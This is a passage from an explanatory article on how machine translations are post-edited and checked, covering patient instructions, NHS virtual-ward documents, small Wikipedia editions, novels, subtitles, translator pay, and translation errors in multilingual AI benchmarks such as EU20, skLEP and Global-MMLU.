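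| Language | Minutes from scratch | Minutes post-editing | Overall quality of post-edited version, compared with professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 13.0 | 11.2 | Higher |
| Spanish | 16.5 | 9.0 | Higher |
| Bengali | 13.5 | 7.5 | Higher |
| Simplified Chinese | 18.8 | 7.4 | Similar |
| Somali | 21.0 | 3.9 | Similar |
| Arabic | 18.0 | 3.5 | Similar |

Post-editing beat professional translation only in the three languages where the post-editors spent the most time. One explanation is that they edited more carefully. Another is that the professionals had spent the least time on their own translations in those languages, which would have made those translations easier to beat.

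Somali is the most worrying case. ChatGPT-4o's drafts were poor, but the post-editors spent under four minutes on each. The linguists rated the results fairly high, though below the professional translations for completeness and fluency. In Armenian, where the drafts were also poor, the editing took almost three times as long and the results were better, but a hospital that used either team would have complied with the rule. The Somali post-editors may have accepted too much of the draft. However, only two linguists per language gave those ratings, and differences between individual editors could also explain the result.

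Neither study counted cultural errors separately, though there are signs of them elsewhere. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), medical translators read Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese translations from 2024 and listed culturally incongruent terms among the things that could harm patients. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a test of Claude Sonnet, the only translation that reviewers flagged for further review had a problem with regional vocabulary. The suggested remedy was to tell the model the patient's nationality.

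The caregivers in Brewster and colleagues' study may have been poor judges of such errors. They had lived in the United States for almost 20 years on average, and nearly all had at least a professional command of English. A parent who arrived last month might be confused by an American reference that these caregivers no longer notice.

All these systems also predate the models of late 2026, which may do much better in Somali and Armenian. If they do, the case for relaxing the rule is stronger. The shortage of translations also supports relaxing it. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. For the rest, the alternative to an unreviewed machine translation may have been instructions in English.

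Lopez and colleagues report that many hospitals have too few translators to meet demand. They want HHS to specify which error rates are acceptable and when machine translation may be released without review. They suggest that, in the meantime, software should occasionally prompt translators to justify leaving a sentence unedited. Such prompts might have slowed the Somali post-editors down, but translators could learn to click through them.

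### Post-editing documents about virtual wards

Health services also translate documents for staff and managers, where the main difficulty can be an institution that exists in only one country. *APEX-VW* (Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues, August 2026) presents a collection of seven British documents, totalling 42,108 words, about the National Health Service's "virtual wards", which provide hospital care at home with remote monitoring. Four systems, one of them based on GPT-5, translated the documents into Spanish in April 2026. Two professionals post-edited the drafts, and a third proofread the results and checked the terminology.

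The usual machine translation of "virtual ward" was *sala virtual*, which a Spanish reader could take for an online meeting room. The linguists replaced it with *unidad de hospitalización virtual*, or "virtual hospitalisation unit". In one document, the term occurred 35 times, with essentially the same poor translation throughout. In another, it occurred 254 times and was translated as *sala virtual* in 219 of them and as several other terms in the rest. One of those was *distrito virtual*, which translates "ward" in the sense of an electoral district.

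Post-editors therefore have to decide once how to handle a culture-specific item and then apply that decision hundreds of times. Their glossary grew from 21 terms to 215 during the project. The Spanish text also grew by about 11 percent as they edited, which Escribe and colleagues take as a sign that many edits explained or restructured it.

The dataset cannot show which system was best, because only one system translated each document. One linguist made between 6 and 10 edits per 100 words and the other between 34 and 55. The second linguist heavily edited the output of two systems, including the one based on GPT-5, so some of the gap may reflect personal habits. The researchers also did not count the errors that remained after editing.

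### Wikipedia and small languages

Unlike the American health rule, which relies on a qualified person, Wikipedia relies on a technical limit. Its Content Translation tool shows volunteers an article beside a machine translation and measures how much of the machine's text they change. By default, the tool blocks publication if more than about 95 percent of the machine's wording remains. Each language edition can ask for a stricter limit.

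This has the same weakness as HTER, because it counts edits without measuring whether they were needed. A volunteer who doesn't know the source language can swap a few synonyms and publish, while a fluent speaker who finds nothing to correct in a short draft may receive a warning. English Wikipedia, whose guidelines call an unedited machine translation "worse than nothing", went further in 2016. Its editors switched off machine translation in the tool and limited publishing through it to accounts with at least 500 edits and 30 days' standing. The account requirement keeps out beginners but doesn't test whether a translator can read the source.

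A large Wikipedia edition can manage with weak rules because thousands of readers will correct a bad article, but small editions often have no such readers. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025 that nearly all the articles in the Greenlandic edition had come from people who did not speak Greenlandic, many of them using machine translation. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Kenneth Wehr, the volunteer who ran the edition, had deleted most of it and finally asked Wikipedia to close it, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions, who could read the articles, told Judah they estimated that between 40 and 60 percent were uncorrected machine translations.

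Such errors lasted for years in the Scots edition of Wikipedia, even though Scots is close enough to English for outsiders to read. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager with little knowledge of Scots had written more than 20,000 of the edition's articles over about seven years. The teenager had worked largely from an online dictionary and meant no harm.

An editor can delete a bad article quickly, but its text may already have spread. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, which is one of the largest collections of online text in some small languages. A model can learn from bad Greenlandic and produce more of it, which another volunteer may then paste into an article.

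### Novels and subtitles

Publishers mostly decide for themselves how much review to pay for. In November 2024, the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced a trial of AI translation into English for fewer than ten commercial novels, with the authors' permission and one round of editing. It chose books whose English rights it did not expect to sell, so no translator would otherwise have been hired.

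In December 2025, the French association of literary translators, ATLF, and a campaign group called En chair et en os ("In flesh and blood") protested that Harlequin's French publisher, part of HarperCollins, was ending its work with the human translators of its romances. An agency, Fluent Planet, would instead run the novels through translation software and have freelancers correct the output. The publisher cited falling sales and the low price of the books, and said that experienced translators would still take part.

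Other services let authors publish translations without a human post-editor. Amazon introduced Kindle Translate for self-published authors in November 2025, at first between English and Spanish and from German into English. Amazon said it did so because fewer than 5 percent of the titles on its site were available in more than one language. The service is free, labels the books as machine translations and checks them automatically before publication. Authors can preview the translation, but this is little help if they can't read the language.

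GlobeScribe, a British service that started in 2025, charges $100 per book for each language. Its founders said that readers in blind tests could not reliably tell its translations from human ones. This is believable because the keen readers in Ferstler and colleagues' study also did little better than guessing. But such tests do not show that the translations were faithful, because readers cannot judge that without the source text.

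Subtitles can reach viewers with even less checking, because streaming services want them within hours of a programme's first broadcast. In July 2025 viewers of an anime series on Crunchyroll noticed the words "ChatGPT said" in the German subtitles. Crunchyroll blamed an outside supplier, which it said had broken its contract by using AI. The supplier's use of AI was only part of the failure, because anyone who watched the episode with those subtitles before release would have caught the mistake.

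### What post-editors earn

Translators object to these changes out of concern for their pay as well as the quality of the books. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 percent of the translators who answered said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to answer.

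Companies commonly pay post-editors by the word, at a lower rate than for translation. Whether post-editors earn less per hour then depends on how much time the draft saves:

Hourly pay compared with translating = share of the full rate ÷ share of the full time

The next table is based on an assumed rate of 60 percent, the figure Google's researchers used in their cost estimates. It applies that rate to times from experiments, none of which paid people this way.

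| Work | Time compared with translating from scratch (%) | Hourly pay compared with translating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient instructions, Somali | 19 | 323 |
| Patient instructions, Spanish | 55 | 110 |
| Atwood's novel, GPT-4 drafts | 55 | 109 |
| Patient instructions, Armenian | 86 | 70 |
| Vonnegut's story | 102 | 59 |
| Atwood's novel, GPT-3.5 drafts | 103 | 58 |

At this rate, post-editors earn less per hour whenever editing takes more than 60 percent as long as a fresh translation. The Armenian linguists, who turned very poor drafts into the highest-rated versions, would have earned 30 percent less per hour. The Somali linguists would have more than tripled their hourly earnings with quick edits that left the text less fluent than a fresh translation.

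Payment by the word penalises the slow work of fixing cultural errors, such as asking a local resident about a joke. Paying by the hour would remove that penalty, but the client would have to trust the post-editor's count of the hours. A client could also pay the full rate for slogans, jokes and subject lines and a lower rate for the rest.

### Readers who notice, errors that last and missing reviewers

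Whether a reader notices an error depends more on the kind of error than on the setting. Nonsense such as "changes in poetry" is obvious to any patient who can read it, as is a stray "ChatGPT said" to any viewer. Readers can easily miss an omission, a slightly wrong dose or a lost joke. Missing a joke does a romance reader very little harm, so a publisher can reasonably tolerate errors that a hospital cannot.

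Being able to undo an error only helps if somebody reports it. A publisher can replace an e-book file overnight, and Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article. But the Scots articles stayed up for years despite being easy to delete. A hospital has much less time, because the patient may take the wrong dose the same evening.

Post-editors are hardest to find in rarer languages, where Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, warns that unchecked machine translation is riskier. An organisation that needs one for Somali or Greenlandic may be willing to pay and still find nobody. France, by contrast, has many professional translators from English, including the ones Harlequin stopped using, so the publisher's decision was about price.

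When there is no reviewer, an encyclopedia can leave the article unpublished, as Wehr decided to do. A hospital can't just withhold the translation, because sending a patient home with English instructions is dangerous too. Jue's alternative is to have a qualified interpreter go through the instructions with the patient by phone or video before the patient leaves. The patient can then ask about anything unclear, which a written translation doesn't allow. But they will have nothing in their own language to consult at home unless someone writes down the interpreted instructions.

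## Checking translated tests of AI models

Machine translation also affects how well language models appear to work in other languages. Researchers often machine-translate an English test, give it to a model and count the correct answers. Software marks the answers, so no reader is there to notice when a translated question no longer makes sense. If nobody post-edits the test, translation errors affect the model's score.

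### How a translation error becomes a wrong score

Translated tests usually keep the English answer key, so a translation error does the most damage when the key no longer fits the translated question. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

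Some MMLU questions describe two actions and ask whether each is "Wrong" or "Not wrong". In a French version, "Wrong" became *Faux* ("false"), which turned a question about morals into one about facts. In a Slovenian version, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" became identical. If either is the right answer, even a model that understands the question has to guess between them.

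The Danish translation of a mathematics problem changed "Tim lives 2 miles away from the school" to 3 km. The conversion is sensible for Danish readers, but the answer key is still based on 2. If the question asked how far Tim travels to school and back, the software would mark the correct answer, 6, wrong because the key lists 4.

Translation can also make a test too easy. In a classic English puzzle, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the model has to work out what "it" refers to. In French, *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine, so the masculine *grand* ("big") shows that "it" is the trophy. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) describes this problem in Winogrande, a large collection of similar puzzles.

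Other errors may not affect the score. In an Estonian problem about a shop that hired 60 workers to play Santa's elves, the translation turned the elves into ghosts or goblins. An Estonian reader would find this odd, but the number of workers is unchanged.

Even a perfect translation can give a misleading result if the question assumes knowledge of the US. The moral questions in MMLU call for answers based on "moral standards in the US", so a model that does well on them in Hindi may still know very little about India.

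### Translation errors in EU20

In a May 2026 study, Thellmann and colleagues estimate how much such errors change scores. They use EU20, a collection of five English tests that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. The tests are MMLU, GSM8K, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

The researchers took 25 items in each of nine languages, including German, French, Estonian and Lithuanian. One professional per language marked the errors using a scheme based on MQM and corrected them with the smallest possible changes. The professionals marked about six errors per item, though many of the items are a paragraph long. Of the four language models tested, GPT-5.2 agreed most closely with the professionals, but its F1 was only 0.55.

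To estimate how translation errors affect scores, the researchers used language models to mark errors in a larger set of 651 translated questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. Eight open models from 2024 and 2025 answered each question in English and in translation. The researchers then compared results on faulty and clean translations, accounting for the language, the test, the model and whether that model had answered the English question correctly.

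A model was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error, depending on which language model had marked the errors. Among questions it could answer in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63 percent of the cases, and multiplying that share by the 6.8-point drop estimated from its markings gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points.

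The models answered 73 percent of the questions correctly in English and 59 percent in translation, a gap of 14 points. If translation errors lowered scores by 4.3 points, they explain less than a third of the gap. The study also predicts what each model would have scored without translation errors, and the gains are only 2.0 to 2.5 points when based on the errors GPT-5.2 marked. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the models being worse at these languages, although GPT-5.2 may have missed some harmful errors.

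All of these figures are correlations. A long, complicated question is more likely to contain a translation error and may also be harder to answer in Lithuanian for other reasons. Taking the English answers into account only partly removes this problem. The researchers had corrected versions of 225 items but did not rerun the models on them, which would have been a more direct test.

Correcting the errors would hardly have changed the ranking of the eight models, because the errors lowered each model's score by a similar amount. A company could therefore use the uncorrected test to find out which of them is best in Danish, but if it wants to know whether a model is good enough for Danish customers, the test would give too low an estimate. The distortion may be larger for the strongest models of late 2026. If a model can answer almost every correctly written question, many of its remaining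 failures will be on questions with the wrong answer key.

Yukhymenko and colleagues used language models to translate four tests into up to eight languages, keeping each question together with its answer options. Small and mid-sized open models scored higher on these translations than on existing ones, by an average of 3.4 points on Winogrande, 2.4 on ARC, 1.6 on HellaSwag and 0.9 on MMLU. The researchers treat the higher scores as evidence of better translation. This is plausible, but a translation that gives answers away would also raise scores, so someone still has to check the questions. On the Bulgarian Winogrande, an older translation made with professional translators gave better results than the automatic one.

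Software can find some faults cheaply. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) checked all of EU20 and found that 327 of the 10,042 HellaSwag questions had empty answer options in at least one language. They also used three language models to look for translation errors. By majority vote, the models judged 73 percent of the ARC items free of errors, but only 19 percent of the HellaSwag items. A team with a small budget for human review should probably start with HellaSwag. The researchers released a repaired version of EU20 but warn that their checks cannot guarantee that a translation is culturally appropriate.

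### Deciding which Slovak questions to edit

A machine-translated test may need few corrections. In *skLEP*, the set of Slovak language tests, three of the nine tasks are machine translations from English. Native speakers post-edited the test questions, changing less than 5 percent of them, but did not edit the training examples.

The check of 60 machine translations described under sampling also tested the post-editors' choices. The post-editors had corrected half of the translations. Three other Slovak speakers read the machine versions and decided by majority vote that only 14 of those 30 had needed correcting. (The article's text gives 15, apparently because it counts the one faulty translation from the other half, which only lacked a capital letter.) But when they saw the edited versions, they judged 28 of the 30 to be better than the machine's.

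The post-editors had evidently improved many translations that were already accurate. That may be worth paying for in a brochure, but smoother wording matters much less in a test unless it affects whether a model can find the answer. Post-editors of tests should therefore first check whether the answer key is still right.

One way to find out is to have a native speaker answer the translated questions without seeing the key. The *skLEP* researchers did this with 200 training examples from two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. The new answers differed from the key in 37 cases:

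| Reason for the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| The Slovak speaker made a mistake | 21 |
| The English key was probably wrong | 9 |
| A translation error changed the answer | 7 |

One of the seven errors was in a sentence about why "the Indian population" did not decline. The English referred to Native Americans, but the Slovak translation referred to the people of India. The sentence is good Slovak, so only someone who knew the context could have caught the mistake.

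Translation errors changed the answer in 3.5 percent of these examples, whereas GPT-5.2 found errors in 63 percent of the EU20 cases. Both figures can be right because the EU20 items are longer and most translation errors don't change the right answer. The method also produces many false alarms, so a second person must check each disagreement. The original answer key has nine probable mistakes, so a team that checks only the translation will miss more than half of the bad answers.

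### American knowledge in Global-MMLU

Correcting the translation does not change the topics of a test's questions. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators read a sample of 2,850 English MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators judged that 28 percent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Such knowledge was needed for 68 percent of the humanities questions, compared with about 3 percent of those in science, technology and mathematics. Of the questions tied to a region, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe.

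The researchers then released the test in 42 languages, using Google Translate, existing human translations and corrections by native speakers. Professionals changed 38.5 percent of the translations they reviewed in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Volunteers working in 11 other languages changed 17.7 percent, perhaps because they had less time. Yukhymenko and colleagues criticize the project for translating questions and answers separately, which left grammatical mismatches in languages such as Ukrainian.

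Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in each language. An average of 3.4 models changed rank from the whole-sample ranking when only culturally neutral questions were counted, and 5.7 when only culturally dependent questions were counted. They concluded that American and European content distorts the rankings.

The comparison exaggerates the role of culture. Culturally neutral questions make up 72 percent of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. More than half of the culturally dependent questions come from the humanities, compared with less than a quarter of the whole sample, so some models may have changed rank only because they were better or worse at history and law.

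### Translated tests and local tests in 2026

A better check is to compare a translated test with one that local people wrote. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues did this in *Gold vs. Translation* (October 2026) with 29 models in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They ranked the models on DeepL's translation of MMLU and again on tests originally written in each language. The agreement score in the table is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

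| Local test | Content | Agreement with translated MMLU | Models in both top fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | 5 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Various exams | 0.87 | 5 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Broadcaster's general-knowledge quizzes | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish Citizen Test | Citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 3 |
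| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Various exams | 0.72 | 3 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3 |

Ignoring ties, a score of 0.89 means that about 19 out of 20 pairs of models rank in the same order on both tests, and a score of 0.51 means that about three out of four do. A Swedish medical exam covers much the same material as an American one, so translated MMLU is a good substitute for the Swedish exam, but it is a poor guide to whether a model knows about Swedish public figures.

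High agreement may partly reflect the choice of models, which ranged from under 2 billion to at least 70 billion parameters, because almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest. The researchers therefore tested whether a model's translated score helped predict its local score after accounting for its size and its reading comprehension in the language. The translated score clearly helped for four of the seven tests, including the Norwegian quizzes. The evidence was weaker for the Danish citizenship exam and the Estonian INCLUDE, and the translated score did not significantly improve the prediction for SwedishFacts.

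SwedishFacts was also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so its low agreement could come from the format as well as the Swedish content. The study cannot separate the two. All five languages are from northern Europe, where school subjects may resemble American ones more than they do elsewhere.

The study casts some doubt on Singh and colleagues' conclusion about rankings. Within translated MMLU, the 29 models ranked almost identically on the neutral and the culturally dependent questions, with agreement of 0.91 to 0.94. Removing the American questions would therefore have changed the rankings little and would not have added any questions about Sweden. *MSQA* (2026), which presents a multilingual set of factual questions built from local sources, similarly argues that translating MMLU adds languages but keeps its focus on the English-speaking world.

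Sorting the questions by culture is also hard to automate. Among questions written in the five northern languages, GPT-5.2 identified 96 percent of those that human annotators had called culturally dependent, but only 62 percent among questions from the English MMLU. It seems to have more trouble detecting American assumptions than Danish ones, so a human from outside the United States should check which questions depend on American assumptions.

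### Correcting, adapting or writing a new test

A post-editor can correct a translated test by restoring what the English question asked, including its American references, or adapt it by changing those references to suit local readers. The two tasks need different instructions because many of the usual repairs for cultural errors would spoil a test. For example, if a question asks when Americans celebrate Labor Day, a note explaining that the holiday marks the end of summer gives away much of the answer.

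Correcting a translated test keeps the questions the same in each language, so scores can be compared. If a model scores 80 percent in English and 65 percent on a well-corrected Estonian version, it probably works less well in Estonian. But the test still covers only what its English-language writers chose to ask, so results on culturally dependent questions are best reported separately, as Singh and colleagues recommend.

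Adaptation makes sense when the test should resemble the work a model will do. A Danish school choosing an AI mathematics tutor wants problems in kilometres and kroner. The post-editor can change 2 miles to 3 km without making the problem much harder or easier, as long as they also recalculate the answer. Replacing a question on American contract law with one on Danish law is a much bigger change. A Danish lawyer has to write the new answer, and nobody knows whether the new question is equally difficult. If the model then does worse in Danish, the cause could be the language, the law or a harder question.

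Sometimes a question must be adapted slightly to keep measuring the same thing. In the French trophy puzzle, a faithful translation reveals the answer through the pronoun's gender. Replacing the suitcase with a bag (*sac*), which is masculine like *trophée*, removes that clue, so the model has to reason again. None of the studies above compared an adapted test with a corrected one, so it is unclear how much such changes affect scores.

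Writing a test locally is the best way to find out what a model knows about a place. Local writers can ask things that no English test would include, and they have no translation errors to correct. They can often save work by using existing exams, as several of the northern tests do. But new tests take longer to make, and their scores cannot be compared across countries. A model that gets 70 percent on the Danish citizenship exam and 60 percent on SwedishFacts is not necessarily better at Danish than at Swedish.

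A developer who wants to claim that a model works well in Sweden therefore needs two tests. A corrected translation of an English test would show how much worse the model performs in Swedish than in English, and a local test would show whether the model knows what Swedes expect it to know.
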